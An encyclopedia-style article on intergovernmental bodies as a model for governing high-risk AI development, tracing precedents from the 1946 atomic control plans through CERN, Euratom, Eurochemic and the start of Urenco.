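# Special-purpose intergovernmental bodies for high-risk AI development: precedents and proposals

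## What a special-purpose intergovernmental body is, and the case for one in AI

A special-purpose intergovernmental body is an organisation that several states create by their own agreement for one task, with its own budget, staff and decision rules. Since 1945 states have founded such bodies to run particle accelerators, enrich uranium, launch rockets, operate communications satellites and build an experimental fusion reactor. They did so when a technology looked too costly, dangerous or contested for one state to handle alone. Since about 2017 researchers and politicians have proposed such a body for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In December 2026 seven European states launched a joint AI laboratory.

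Political scientists use the related term "task-specific" organisation. Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019), in *The Basic Set-Up*, distinguish these from general-purpose organisations, which build on a sense of community among peoples and leave the scope of cooperation open. Task-specific organisations have a narrow focus that lets states work together however much they differ. They test the theory on seventy-six organisations between 1950 and 2010. If they are right, a narrow body is the kind that rivals could join. This matters in AI because most of the leading laboratories are in the United States and China, as the London policy institute Chatham House points out.

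States that want influence over AI also have three more familiar options. First, they can give an existing agency a new task. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, already runs an initiative called AI for Good, which *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) counts among the early efforts to build international agreement on AI's opportunities and risks. But the agency keeps its existing members, voting rules and budget, whether or not they suit the new work. Second, a government can run a national programme and invite foreign partners on its own terms. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies, compared the legal forms of very large research facilities in a 2023 policy paper, and listed stability as the strength of national institutes and restricted international participation as their weakness.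 Third, governments can leave AI development to companies and regulate them. The companies' owners then decide what to make, and each regulator sets limits within its own jurisdiction.

The member states of a special-purpose body decide together what it does. Chatham House argues that the legal form also protects the work from political pressure. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has the immunities of an intergovernmental organisation and governments fund it directly, which Chatham House argues shields it better than even a national laboratory.

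### What the founding agreement fixes

A founding agreement has to settle at least the body's purpose, membership, voting rules, funding, location, ownership of results and terms of withdrawal. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) covers all of these in a few pages, and the version that took effect in 1971 provides an example of each.

CERN's Convention limits it to fundamental nuclear research and closely related work, and rules out work for military requirements. All existing members must agree before an outside state can join. Each member chooses which programmes to take part in, but at least one must belong to the basic programme. Optional programmes are paid for and governed only by the members that choose to join them.

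Each member state has one vote in CERN's Council, and ordinary decisions need a simple majority. Adopting the budget requires two-thirds of the members present and voting, while approving a new programme or appointing a Director-General requires two-thirds of all members. A state loses its vote if its arrears exceed its combined contributions for the current and previous years, unless the Council excuses it. The main alternative to equal votes is weighted voting, which gives members votes in proportion to their shares, payments or use. The OECD cautions that partners may find the voting rule hard to change later, even if a change would be desirable.

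CERN's members pay in proportion to national income, on a scale the Council resets every three years, and the Council may cap any one member's share of a programme. A country that joins later makes a special contribution towards equipment the existing members have already bought, which reduces what those members owe. In other organisations, members make in-kind contributions, supplying components or services instead of money. Some of these organisations also have a geographic return rule, under which a member's industry receives contracts in proportion to what the member pays.

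Choosing a site also raises legal questions. The body needs legal personality to own property and sign contracts, and it usually wants privileges and immunities, such as exemption from some taxes and lawsuits. CERN's Convention leaves these to separate agreements with each member, and calls for a fuller agreement with any state that hosts a laboratory. CERN's staff may not take instructions from any government, including the host's. The Convention could not take effect until seven states, including Switzerland as the host, had ratified it.

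CERN's members agreed to publish its results or make them generally available in some other way. That rule works for knowledge that nobody wants to sell or hide. A body whose product is valuable or dangerous needs benefit-sharing rules, which set out who receives the income, the access or the products.

Founders least like to discuss what happens when a member leaves. Members of CERN could not give notice until the Convention had been in force for seven years, and a withdrawal takes effect only at the end of the following financial year. If the organisation dissolves, the remaining members divide any surplus in proportion to what they have paid, so a state that has already left gets nothing. The OECD advises partners to agree in advance on concrete steps in case one of them leaves, and the break with Russia after its invasion of Ukraine shows why. Russia paid slightly more than a quarter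 of the budget of the European XFEL, an X-ray laser in Germany. After the invasion, the other states refused new agreements with Russian institutions and suspended existing ones, but continued to respect the facility's legal obligations. At FAIR, an accelerator under construction in Germany, the break left the remaining members with higher costs.

The agreement need not be a treaty that creates a full international organisation. Hallonsten (2012) found almost as many legal arrangements as there are European research collaborations. Some agreements resemble treaties, and others set up a private company with the states as shareholders. According to the OECD, full international organisations last and withstand shocks but take very long to set up. The OECD also considers a company based on an international agreement stable, though exposed to its largest member's troubles, and a loose consortium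 flexible but less able to secure long-term funding. The seven European states have chosen a mixture for their AI laboratory. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, they plan a public consortium that will be the shareholder of a non-profit company, which will do the research.

### Frontier AI and its risks

Most current AI systems learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems, and training a leading model can take thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre. Training produces the model weights, a very long list of learned numbers. Chips are easier to control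 than weights because they are physical, a government can count them, and a small number of firms dominate key steps in making them. Weights are a computer file, and anyone who copies that file has the model.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The systems that qualify change quickly. Ho and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the frontier models of a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The term refers to a level of ability, whereas "frontier" refers only to a lead over other systems.

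People who call advanced AI development high-risk usually cite misuse first, then accidents. In 2023, Ho and colleagues pointed to AI systems that could already invent or reinvent dangerous chemicals and solve basic problems in synthetic biology, and to AI that could search software for weaknesses and write code to attack infrastructure. Accidents are a concern because engineers find it hard to build a system that acts as intended in new circumstances, and as systems improve, people have more reason to use them where a failure would do great damage. Both kinds of harm can cross borders, so a country's own regulation protects it only in part. Experts disagree about how bad the harm could be, and in particular about whether advanced AI could cause human extinction.

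### Operating bodies and inspection bodies

An operating body owns, builds or runs the technology, as CERN does with particle accelerators. An inspection body sets rules for technology that others build, or checks it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, sends inspectors to nuclear plants to verify that no material has gone into weapons. An operating body needs money, machines and skilled staff. An inspection body can be much smaller, but it needs access to facilities it does not own. Ho and colleagues expect some states to hesitate to grant that access, because inspectors might expose secrets to an adversary and other states might cheat undetected.

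Discussions of a "CERN for AI" or an "IAEA for AI" often confuse the two kinds of body, partly because of the names. The IAEA, for example, also has a bank of nuclear fuel. Ho and colleagues treat the agency as a precedent for an organisation that would set AI standards and perhaps monitor compliance, but treat its fuel bank as a precedent for a partnership that would acquire or develop powerful AI and give members access to it.

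"CERN for AI" refers to an even wider range of proposals. Sastry and colleagues list a computing centre open to any large research project, a laboratory that trains frontier models, a laboratory for public goods such as clean energy and medical research, and a laboratory that studies how to understand and control the behaviour of AI. Chatham House writes mainly about a safety laboratory, which it thinks would be unlikely to control the most capable systems itself and so would have to rely on companies for access to them. All of these would be operating bodies, because they would run their own computing facilities. Only the laboratory that trains frontier models would build the technology that people are alarmed about.

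The most far-reaching design is a sole developer, an operating body that alone has permission to develop the most capable AI systems. This design requires inspection to check that nobody else is developing them.

### Four arguments for building AI jointly

Sastry and colleagues collect the main arguments for a joint AI project, though they disagree about whether it would be desirable.

1. States that expect a rival to gain a great advantage from AI have a reason to hurry, and to go easy on their own developers.
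2. A state with a share in a joint project has less to fear from falling behind on its own.
3. The rivals join, and each can satisfy itself that no other keeps a comparable project in secret.
4. Therefore a joint project takes away the reason to hurry.

The argument depends on the rivals joining and being able to trust what they see. Sastry and colleagues suggest that trust might grow if each state raises its investment a little as the others raise theirs, and withholds money if it has safety or security concerns. As the sums grow, it becomes less likely that a participant could be hiding a project of similar size. States would need strong enough incentives to start this process. Ho and colleagues offer a weaker version that does not require full membership. In it, a neutral coalition with capable AI of its own makes losing the race less disastrous for any state.

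The argument from cost is older, and it is the one that built the accelerators.

1. Frontier AI takes more compute than a given state can or will pay for alone.
2. States can share a large computing cluster, much as physicists share an accelerator.
3. Therefore states that want frontier AI of their own should pay for a cluster together.

This argument depends on the cost relative to a country's budget, since the United States may be able to afford a sum that Luxembourg cannot. Sastry and colleagues observe that CERN, the International Space Station and the fusion project ITER all had fixed costs that single universities and even some countries could not afford, and they expect the same of frontier compute. They suggest that countries might also share the cost of chip factories. Chatham House notes that processors and servers are modular, unlike the equipment for large physics projects, so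 a joint AI laboratory could grow much faster than earlier scientific megaprojects did.

A further argument concerns the hazard itself.

1. Every additional frontier developer is one more place where a thief can copy the weights or an accident can begin.
2. A joint body can put its work under one strict set of safeguards, and pause when a member raises a serious concern.
3. The joint project takes the place of other frontier developers.
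4. Therefore joint development makes frontier AI safer.

The conclusion holds only if the joint laboratory replaces existing companies, because a laboratory that opens alongside them adds another development site. Sastry and colleagues therefore discuss consolidating a significant fraction of frontier development in one institution. They make the case conditional on each additional developer bringing large risks from the outset, and they note the opposing view that several independent attempts at safety would make faster progress than one.

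The last argument is about who decides and who gains.

1. Decisions about frontier AI affect people in every country.
2. A company answers to its owners, and a national project answers to one government.
3. A joint body gives the countries affected real votes, and real access to what it makes.
4. Therefore a joint body spreads control and benefit more widely than a company or a national project would.

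This argument depends on how votes are distributed and who gets access to the model, and making the body international does not guarantee that either is shared widely. Sastry and colleagues think the body's claim to legitimacy is strongest when its members are democratically accountable and come from all regions. They describe several ways to provide access. Customers in member countries could use the model remotely, or the body could transfer the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country, which would then need very strong security against theft. The body could also publish the weights once better models exist. Ho and colleagues add that private developers may neglect some languages and set prices that poorer societies cannot afford, but that access alone does little for a country without the education and infrastructure to use the model.

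These arguments call for different kinds of organisation. A few friendly states are enough to share costs, but a body meant to end a race must include the rivals. Keeping AI safe through a single set of safeguards requires a monopoly or something close to one. Spreading the benefits widely requires distributing the technology widely, and Ho and colleagues warn that an organisation that gives many countries powerful general-purpose AI may struggle to avoid spreading the dangerous uses too.

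## Plans for international ownership of atomic energy, 1945 to 1957

In 1946 the United States proposed to put the dangerous parts of atomic energy under a single international owner. It was then the only country with atomic bombs and had dropped two on Japan in August 1945. In November 1945 it had joined Britain and Canada in declaring that no nation could keep a monopoly on the weapon and that no adequate military defence against it existed. The three countries called for a UN commission, and the Soviet Union joined their call in December. In January 1946 the General Assembly created the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission without a dissenting vote. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, the Soviet Union initiated the clause that made the commission accountable to the Security Council on security matters. Each of five powers could veto the Council's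 decisions and so block the commission's proposals.

American officials at first thought of control mainly as inspection. Vannevar Bush, who had run wartime research, suggested in November 1945 that states first share basic science and then admit UN inspectors while they exchanged more sensitive information. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. A plan for international ownership followed within four months (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*).

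### Why inspection alone looked hopeless

Five consultants to the State Department wrote the new plan. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. The other members were J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, and three executives of telephone, chemical and electrical companies. The group answered to a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, so historians call its work the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

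In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) argued that civilian and weapons programmes use the same mines and plants for most of the process. Natural uranium contains a small share of uranium-235, which a plant can separate out, and a reactor can turn some of the rest into plutonium. Either material can fuel a power station or a bomb. If a treaty forbade only the bomb, every state could lawfully do nearly everything needed to make one, and inspectors would have to work out what each state intended.

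The consultants thought no inspectorate could manage this. They cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which separates uranium-235, would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. They would also see industrial secrets, which the consultants expected Americans to resent as much as anyone. The consultants thought few able scientists would take a job that consisted of looking for bad faith. Those who did would soon fall behind in their field and be unable to search intelligently for a factory that used a principle they had never heard of.

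The consultants gave most weight to the political problems with inspection. Each inspection calls a government's word into question, and a state that suspects its neighbour of cheating has a strong reason to cheat as well. More inspectors would not remove that motive while states competed for uranium and built plants that they could convert to weapons production. The consultants still regarded inspection as vital, but they wanted other measures to make it manageable.

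### Dangerous and safe activities

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that only an international body be allowed to carry out activities that could lead to a bomb, whatever their purpose. If only that body may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation, even if its owner says it is for peaceful use. Other states are therefore warned at the start of the process, when a bomb is still years away.

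This worked only because no natural substance except uranium could sustain a chain reaction, and rich uranium ores occurred only under special geological conditions. Thorium could also yield bomb material, but only with a substantial amount of uranium to start the process.

The consultants called an activity dangerous if it solved one of three problems for a bomb-maker: finding the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and making the weapon.

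| Activity | Who would run it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Radioactive tracers in medicine and research | States and private bodies | No use in a weapon |
| Small research reactors | States and private bodies, under licence | Too little material, and fuel unsuitable for bombs |
| Large power reactors that burn fuel without making more | States and private bodies, under licence and some supervision | Two or three years from theft of the fuel to a few bombs |
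| Mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | International body only | Raw material |
| Separating uranium-235 | International body only | Bomb material |
| Reactors and plants that produce plutonium | International body only | Bomb material |
| Research on atomic explosives | International body only | Weapon design |

The licensed reactors depended on denaturing, which meant mixing the fuel with a substance that would make it unusable in a bomb but still usable in a reactor. Making this fuel would also generate power, so the consultants expected about half of all atomic electricity to come from the international body's own plants.

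Denaturing was the weakest part of the scheme. Within two weeks of publication, public doubts led the army general in charge of the bomb project to convene its leading scientists on the question, according to the State Department press release *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Zaidi and Dafoe's claim that denaturing is impossible is too sweeping for uranium, since reactor fuel with less than 5 per cent uranium-235 cannot explode without further enrichment. But plutonium has no comparable diluent, because chemists can separate it from other elements. The consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous to move, and they made the international body responsible for redrawing it.

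### The Atomic Development Authority

The proposed Atomic Development Authority would have belonged to the United Nations but had its own charter, and it would have recruited staff from many countries. It would have owned or leased every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, run the dangerous plants and kept the stockpiles. States would have leased denatured fuel from it. The Authority would thus have been both a monopoly operator and an inspector of whatever it licensed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that Emery-Xu and colleagues revived this design for AI in 2024.

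Running the plants was supposed to make inspection easier for the Authority. People who built reactors would know where a violator might hide something, and engineers who came to help with a leased reactor would see how its operators used it. The Authority could also choose ores, processes and plant layouts that made theft easy to detect. The consultants suggested that if the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it take its evidence to a body like the International Court, which could ask the state to grant access.

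Barnard and colleagues did not believe that guards could prevent a state from seizing the Authority's plants on its own soil. They proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one state seized those within its borders, the others would have similar plants within theirs and need not fall behind. They also wanted stockpiles kept small. Awkwardly, spreading the plants meant that the Authority would have to build plants capable of making bomb material in countries that had none, presumably including the Soviet Union.

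The consultants left much to negotiation, including how to compensate the owners of uranium reserves, which mines to work when the world needed only some of them, and how an international agency would sell electricity inside a national economy.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American position. Baruch addressed the UN commission on 14 June 1946, in a speech which Atomic Archive reprints as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). His plan kept the proposed Authority, its monopoly on dangerous work, and the distribution of atomic plants around the world.

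The consultants had explained how other states would learn of a violation, but said little about how those states should respond. Baruch added penalties, which he wanted the treaty to fix in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb, separating bomb material or seizing one of the Authority's plants. He also suggested holding individuals responsible, as the Allies were then doing at Nuremberg.

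The Security Council could punish a state only if all five permanent members agreed, so each of them could block its own punishment. Baruch demanded that no state be able to veto punishment for breaking a promise not to develop or use atomic energy for destruction. He argued that a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and that a long debate in the Council would use up the time left to respond. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that the veto was worth arguing over, because if the agreement broke down, the only real sanction was the threat of war, which the other powers could make without a vote.

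Baruch was vaguer about mining than the consultants, who had wanted the Authority to do all of it. He asked for "dominion" over uranium and thorium and let the form of control depend on the deposit, which Zaidi and Dafoe read as shifting mining and refining to private industry. They suggest he may have made his changes to protect business or limit the American loss if the plan failed, and that he may also have disliked presenting a plan that other people had written.

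### The Soviet counter-proposal

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a draft convention that did not create an Authority. States would promise never to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy any they had within three months of the treaty's entry into force. Each state would also pass laws to punish violators, within six months according to the N.Z. Press Association's contemporary dispatch *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. The veto would remain, one UN committee would organise the exchange of scientific information, and another would ensure that states kept the agreement.

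Gromyko later denied wanting states to be the only judges of their own conduct. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported that on 31 July he told a committee that the Security Council could impose sanctions too. He also said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control.

He objected to ownership most clearly in a speech of March 1947, summarised in the newspaper report *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* (Papers Past). He argued that unlimited control by an international authority would mean unlimited interference in a country's internal affairs, and that countries would end up dividing the profits according to their shares. The objection had some merit. Inspectors only visit a plant, whereas the Authority would have owned mines and power stations inside the Soviet planned economy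 and decided which of them ran. The United States, unlike the Soviet Union, could expect a friendly majority in any such body.

### Control first or disarmament first

Both governments said that they wanted a world without national atomic weapons. They disagreed about who should take the first risk.

The American plan put international control before disarmament. The Authority would begin with uranium and thorium, then move on to production plants, and deal with explosives last. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only when the control system was working and the penalties were in place. Barnard and colleagues reassured American readers that if the effort collapsed during the transition, the United States would still be in a favourable position because it would have plants on its own soil. The Soviet Union had little reason to find this reassuring, since it would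 have opened its territory to foreign geologists at the outset while the American arsenal stayed as it was. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since the United States could abandon the process partway and lose little. They attribute it to Baruch, but the consultants had already made control of raw materials the Authority's first job.

Under the Soviet sequence, the United States would have destroyed its bombs within three months, before anyone could reliably tell whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Baruch had ruled this out in advance, saying that a country needed more than words before it gave up a winning weapon.

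Delegates could not judge the American plan without some facts that the United States had kept secret. Acheson's committee estimated that these facts might save a capable country as much as a year on a five-year bomb programme. It suggested disclosing secrets in at least four stages, ending with information on how to build the bomb.

Other proposals had less rigid sequences. In December 1945 the State Department had taken a plan to Moscow under which one stage could begin before the previous one was complete. By January 1952 the Soviet Union had its own atomic bombs. That month its delegation proposed that the ban and international control take effect at the same time, according to a US government chronology posted online by ICAAD, a human rights organisation.

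### The vote and the reasons for failure

The same ICAAD chronology dates the commission's vote to 30 December 1946. Ten members approved the essentials of the American plan, none opposed it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Since the plan still had to pass the Security Council, the Soviet abstention amounted to a veto. The Council sent the question back to the commission in March 1947. In May 1948 the commission admitted it had reached a stalemate, and the talks stopped in November 1949, shortly after the first Soviet atomic test.

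Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough causes to produce the failure. The two powers had conflicting interests around the world, mistrust had grown since early 1945, and both continued their bomb programmes during the talks. Wu adds causes on the American side. The army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946, which made the bomb more important to American defence and so harder to give up. That summer Congress forbade the exchange of industrial atomic information with other countries until it was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. Wu also criticises the American negotiators for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union required.

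Some historians doubt that either government wanted an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe write that by mid-1946 the Truman administration had given up whatever hope it had of one and kept negotiating for propaganda. They cite Shane Maddock for the harsher view that Baruch designed his plan as a propaganda ploy from the start, and Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko for a similar judgement of Gromyko's proposal, which may also have served to draw out information about the American programme. The introduction to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's collection of Soviet documents, *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, is more guarded. It says that Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov followed the negotiations carefully but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or desirable.

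Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that the evidence for Soviet motives is thinner than for American ones, because historians have written much less about the Soviet side. The suspicion of bad faith does not extend to the consultants, who by all indications thought their plan could work. It remains unknown whether the plan could have worked, because the Authority was never created.

### From "Atoms for Peace" to the IAEA

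President Eisenhower proposed a smaller version of the idea on 8 December 1953, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly. Governments with nuclear programmes would contribute uranium and fissionable material from their stocks to an international agency, which would store and guard the material and release it for use in medicine, agriculture and electricity generation. Governments would keep their mines, their plants and any weapons they did not choose to give up. Eisenhower recommended the plan partly because states could begin it without first agreeing on a worldwide system of inspection.

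A conference at the United Nations approved the Statute of this agency, the IAEA, in October 1956, and it took effect in July 1957. The Statute allows the agency a much larger operating role than it ever took on. Article III permits it to acquire its own plants. Article IX lets members hand over nuclear material for it to store and supply, and requires it to avoid concentrating large amounts in one country or region, a rule that resembles the consultants' balance of stockpiles. Under Article XII, it can require states to deposit surplus fissionable material from projects it assists. But members contribute only what they choose and can trade directly with each other. If a state breaks the rules, the agency's board can cut off assistance and report the matter to the Security Council, where the veto applies, much as Gromyko had wanted.

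Members gave the IAEA little nuclear material to store. The United States and other suppliers generally preferred direct agreements with the buyers of their reactors and fuel, which let them choose their customers and set the conditions. Uranium was also more plentiful than governments had expected in the 1940s. The agency's inspection work grew instead, especially after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliged members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material, whoever had supplied it. Eisenhower had recommended the agency as a way to start without worldwide inspection, but it became mainly an inspector. Calls for an "IAEA for AI", which *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) attributes to academics, technology executives and the UN Secretary-General, usually refer to this inspection role.

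The consultants had called the prospects hopeless if nations carried out the dangerous activities themselves. Iraq's case supports their view, since it accepted IAEA inspections and still ran a secret weapons programme until the Gulf War of 1991. Japan and Germany, however, have had enrichment plants under inspection for decades without building a bomb, partly because of their alliances with the United States.

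One part of the operating idea survives in a reserve of low-enriched uranium that the IAEA opened in October 2019 at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. The agency owns the uranium, up to 90 tonnes, which is about enough to load one large power reactor. A member state that has accepted full safeguards can buy from the reserve if its normal supply fails and it cannot find fuel elsewhere. Donors paid about 150 million dollars for the reserve, a third of it from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American foundation with backing from the investor Warren Buffett. A country that can count on fuel has less reason to build an enrichment plant, which could also make material for bombs. The uranium contains less than 5 per cent uranium-235, which makes it close to the denatured fuel that the Authority would have leased out. However, the IAEA bought it from companies that had enriched it in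 plants the agency does not own.

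## European laboratories and nuclear fuel companies, 1949 to the present

The UN talks on atomic energy ended without creating an Authority, but they helped to start CERN. The physicists who advised government delegations at the talks learned to work with diplomats. Kowarski (1961), in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*, traces the plan for a joint European laboratory to private talks among these advisers, including Oppenheimer. Over the next two decades, Western European governments founded CERN for basic physics and three other bodies for the nuclear industry: Euratom, Eurochemic and Urenco. CERN and Urenco still do the work their founders intended. Eurochemic stopped processing fuel after eight years, and Euratom never became the centre of European reactor development.

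### CERN

In 1947 a new accelerator in California began to produce discoveries, and European physicists had no comparable machine. Around 1950 no single European government was willing to pay for one. Politicians who favoured European unity were looking for joint projects with tangible results. The physicists and politicians came together publicly in December 1949 at a cultural conference in Lausanne. Raoul Dautry, who ran the French atomic energy commission, read out a message from the physicist Louis de Broglie that proposed an international laboratory with more money than any national one.

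Atomic energy attracted public money, but it also made governments secretive and inclined to work alone. Kowarski explains that the planners therefore chose high-energy physics as their subject, the study of particles at energies far above those in a reactor. It was close enough to uranium fission for a success to help national programmes, but it did not involve its secrets.

Pierre Auger, the head of natural sciences at UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, took charge of the planning. Italy, France and Belgium pledged his first funds, about 10,000 dollars. Auger picked scientists to take part in a personal capacity, whereas governments usually appointed official experts to negotiate such projects from the start. The scientists worked out the aims and costs before any government had to take a position. In May 1951 they suggested building an accelerator at least equal to any in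 the world and a smaller, conventional one that could start sooner. They also suggested a temporary organisation to draw up the plans, at a cost of 200,000 to 250,000 dollars, and promised every member free use of the drawings.

Eleven governments signed an agreement on the temporary organisation in February 1952. The agreement required so little money that enough of them ratified it within three months for it to take effect. Britain preferred to remain an observer, but it donated money and took part almost as a member. The Eastern European members of UNESCO had not replied to their invitations.

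Some experts wanted to build CERN around an existing national centre, notably Niels Bohr's institute in Copenhagen. The member states decided to build a new laboratory instead, and chose Geneva over Copenhagen, Arnhem and a site near Paris. They left the theoretical work in Copenhagen for the first few years. Local opposition in Geneva led to a referendum, in which more than 70 per cent voted to accept CERN.

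Twelve states signed the CERN Convention on 1 July 1953, when planners estimated the cost at 130 million Swiss francs over seven years. Ratification took another fifteen months. In the meantime, scientists gave up secure jobs and moved to Geneva, and excavation began in May 1954, four months before CERN legally existed. Governments spent about 3.7 million francs between May 1952 and September 1954, and this money would have been largely wasted if ratification had failed.

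The smaller machine started in 1957. The members had approved an energy of at least 10 billion electronvolts for the larger one. In 1952 physicists at Brookhaven, an American laboratory, invented a way to focus the beam more tightly, and CERN's designers used it to aim for 20 to 30 billion. Brookhaven's scientists helped them, then began a similar machine of their own. CERN finished first, in November 1959.

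Kowarski gives three reasons for this success. The planners aimed at a specific and very ambitious machine, which attracted people more than a general appeal to cooperation would have. Scientists helped design the organisation as well as the equipment. The modest first stage let technical work continue while governments completed the legal work. Kowarski led one of the planning groups, and CERN published his account, so it may give the planners too much credit. American goodwill and post-war enthusiasm for European unity also helped.

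CERN's rules made it easier for countries that competed for scientific prestige to accept one another as equals. Since CERN had to publish its results, no member could gain a private lead from a machine that all of them had paid for. The ban on military work kept the laboratory out of national weapons programmes, including that of Britain, which had tested its first bomb in October 1952. The Convention also let any member withhold information on grounds of national security, and under it CERN's laboratories were to avoid duplicating research in national ones. The larger countries gave up little by accepting equal votes, because the Council was dividing up experiments and budgets rather than profits or weapons. Each country could claim a share in one of the world's best machines, when the realistic alternative was a second-rate machine at home.

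De Broglie's message had already argued that science was an easier field for joint work than others because material and national interests played a smaller part in it. Many later projects that borrowed CERN's name lacked that advantage, and critics say Europe's plans for AI do not follow CERN's model.

### Euratom

Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany founded the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) in 1957 to help them build a nuclear power industry, so material interests were present from the start. CVCE's *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials* describes a fierce dispute between 1955 and 1957 over whether Euratom should own the members' nuclear fuel and control its supply. France argued that a monopoly would give every member access without discrimination and allow effective checks on how they used the fuel. It also hoped that Euratom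 would have influence in nuclear affairs comparable to that of the United States and the Soviet Union.

France got its monopoly, but largely in name. Under the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), the Community owns all "special fissile materials", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, that fall under its safeguards. But anyone who has lawfully acquired this material has an unlimited right to use and consume it, subject to the treaty's rules on safeguards, supply, and health and safety. A power company may therefore burn fuel that formally belongs to Euratom. The safeguards do not cover material a member has set aside for defence, so Euratom does not own that material, and France could make plutonium for its bombs.

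Euratom has legal title to fissile material but, unlike the Authority proposed in 1946, does not run the mines or plants. Its title gives inspectors a legal basis for keeping account of the material, but does not let Euratom decide which reactors a country builds.

The Euratom Treaty also created a supply agency to secure equal access to ores and fuel. Producers inside the Community must offer their material to the agency before they use, transfer or store it, and the agency has the first option to buy. These powers would have mattered greatly in a shortage, but none came. Power companies generally negotiated their own purchases and then had the agency sign the contracts.

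Euratom's joint reactor research fared worse. It set up its own laboratories, the largest at Ispra in Italy, and used them to develop ORGEL, a heavy-water reactor cooled by an organic liquid. No electricity company adopted it. France had its own gas-cooled reactors, and West German manufacturers were building reactors that used ordinary water, a technology first commercialised in the United States. Each government had a domestic industry to support and little reason to fund a competing design. When Euratom's second five-year research programme ended in 1967, the members could not agree on a third and adopted annual programmes instead.

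The Euratom Treaty did not require members to choose between joint and national work. It allows the Commission to support their research programmes with contracts and materials, but not subsidies. Members could accept this help and still put most of their effort into their own reactors. CERN's members were less tempted to favour national work, since none of them could sell the findings of accelerator research.

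### Eurochemic

Eurochemic had a narrower job than Euratom. It was a company for reprocessing used reactor fuel, which means dissolving the fuel and chemically separating the remaining uranium and plutonium for reuse. In the late 1950s, Europe's only reprocessing plants were at Windscale in Britain and Marcoule in France.

Thirteen governments signed Eurochemic's founding convention in December 1957, and it took effect in July 1959. The company's *Activity Report 1981* (1982) describes it as a joint stock company whose shareholders could be governments, public institutions or businesses. Three countries held more than half of the shares. The company built its plant at Mol in Belgium and divided the construction among contractors from the participating countries, so that each gained experience of building a high-technology nuclear plant. According to Eurochemic, construction took more than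 six years.

The plant opened in 1966. By the end of 1974, it had reprocessed 182 tonnes of natural and low-enriched uranium and 30.6 tonnes of highly enriched fuel elements, according to the European Nuclear Society's *Eurochemic*. It handled many types of fuel, which was useful when European countries were still experimenting with different reactors. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *EUROCHEMIC 1956-90*, the announcement of the official history, credits the company with an outstanding contribution to nuclear chemistry in Europe, especially by training specialists.

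Eurochemic failed commercially. Its founders had wanted its plant, which could process at most 60 tonnes of uranium a year, to become the nucleus of a European reprocessing industry. *European Company for the Chemical Processing of Irradiated Fuels*, from the Historical Archives of the European Union, attributes the failure to the plant's small size and to competition from national projects. According to the Eurochemic website, France and Germany left the partnership soon after the plant opened so that they could reprocess fuel on an industrial scale themselves. The website calls the company's international structure its Achilles heel.

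That description puts too much blame on Eurochemic's structure. A pilot plant is a sensible way to share the cost of learning a new process, and Eurochemic taught its members well. But members could then build bigger plants at home and keep the income. The founders expected the same company to train its future competitors and to outsell them. They could have accepted it as a training centre or agreed to build the large plants jointly too. They did neither, and reprocessing ended in the mid-1970s. More than 190 employees maintained the idle plant during the next ten years of uncertainty.

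### Urenco and the Treaty of Almelo

Urenco enriches uranium with gas centrifuges. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 moves towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the centre richer in uranium-235. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant passes it through thousands of them. With enough passes, the same machines can make bomb material. They also use much less electricity than the older diffusion method and fit into an ordinary-looking building.

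Governments understood the danger of secret centrifuge plants before Urenco existed. Union Carbide, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission, judged in a report later published by the National Security Archive that a small secret plant "would not be too difficult" to build. The report judged that even a relatively undeveloped country could build one, though it would need foreign help to do so quickly. In the 1960s the United States pressed the Netherlands and other countries to classify their centrifuge work.

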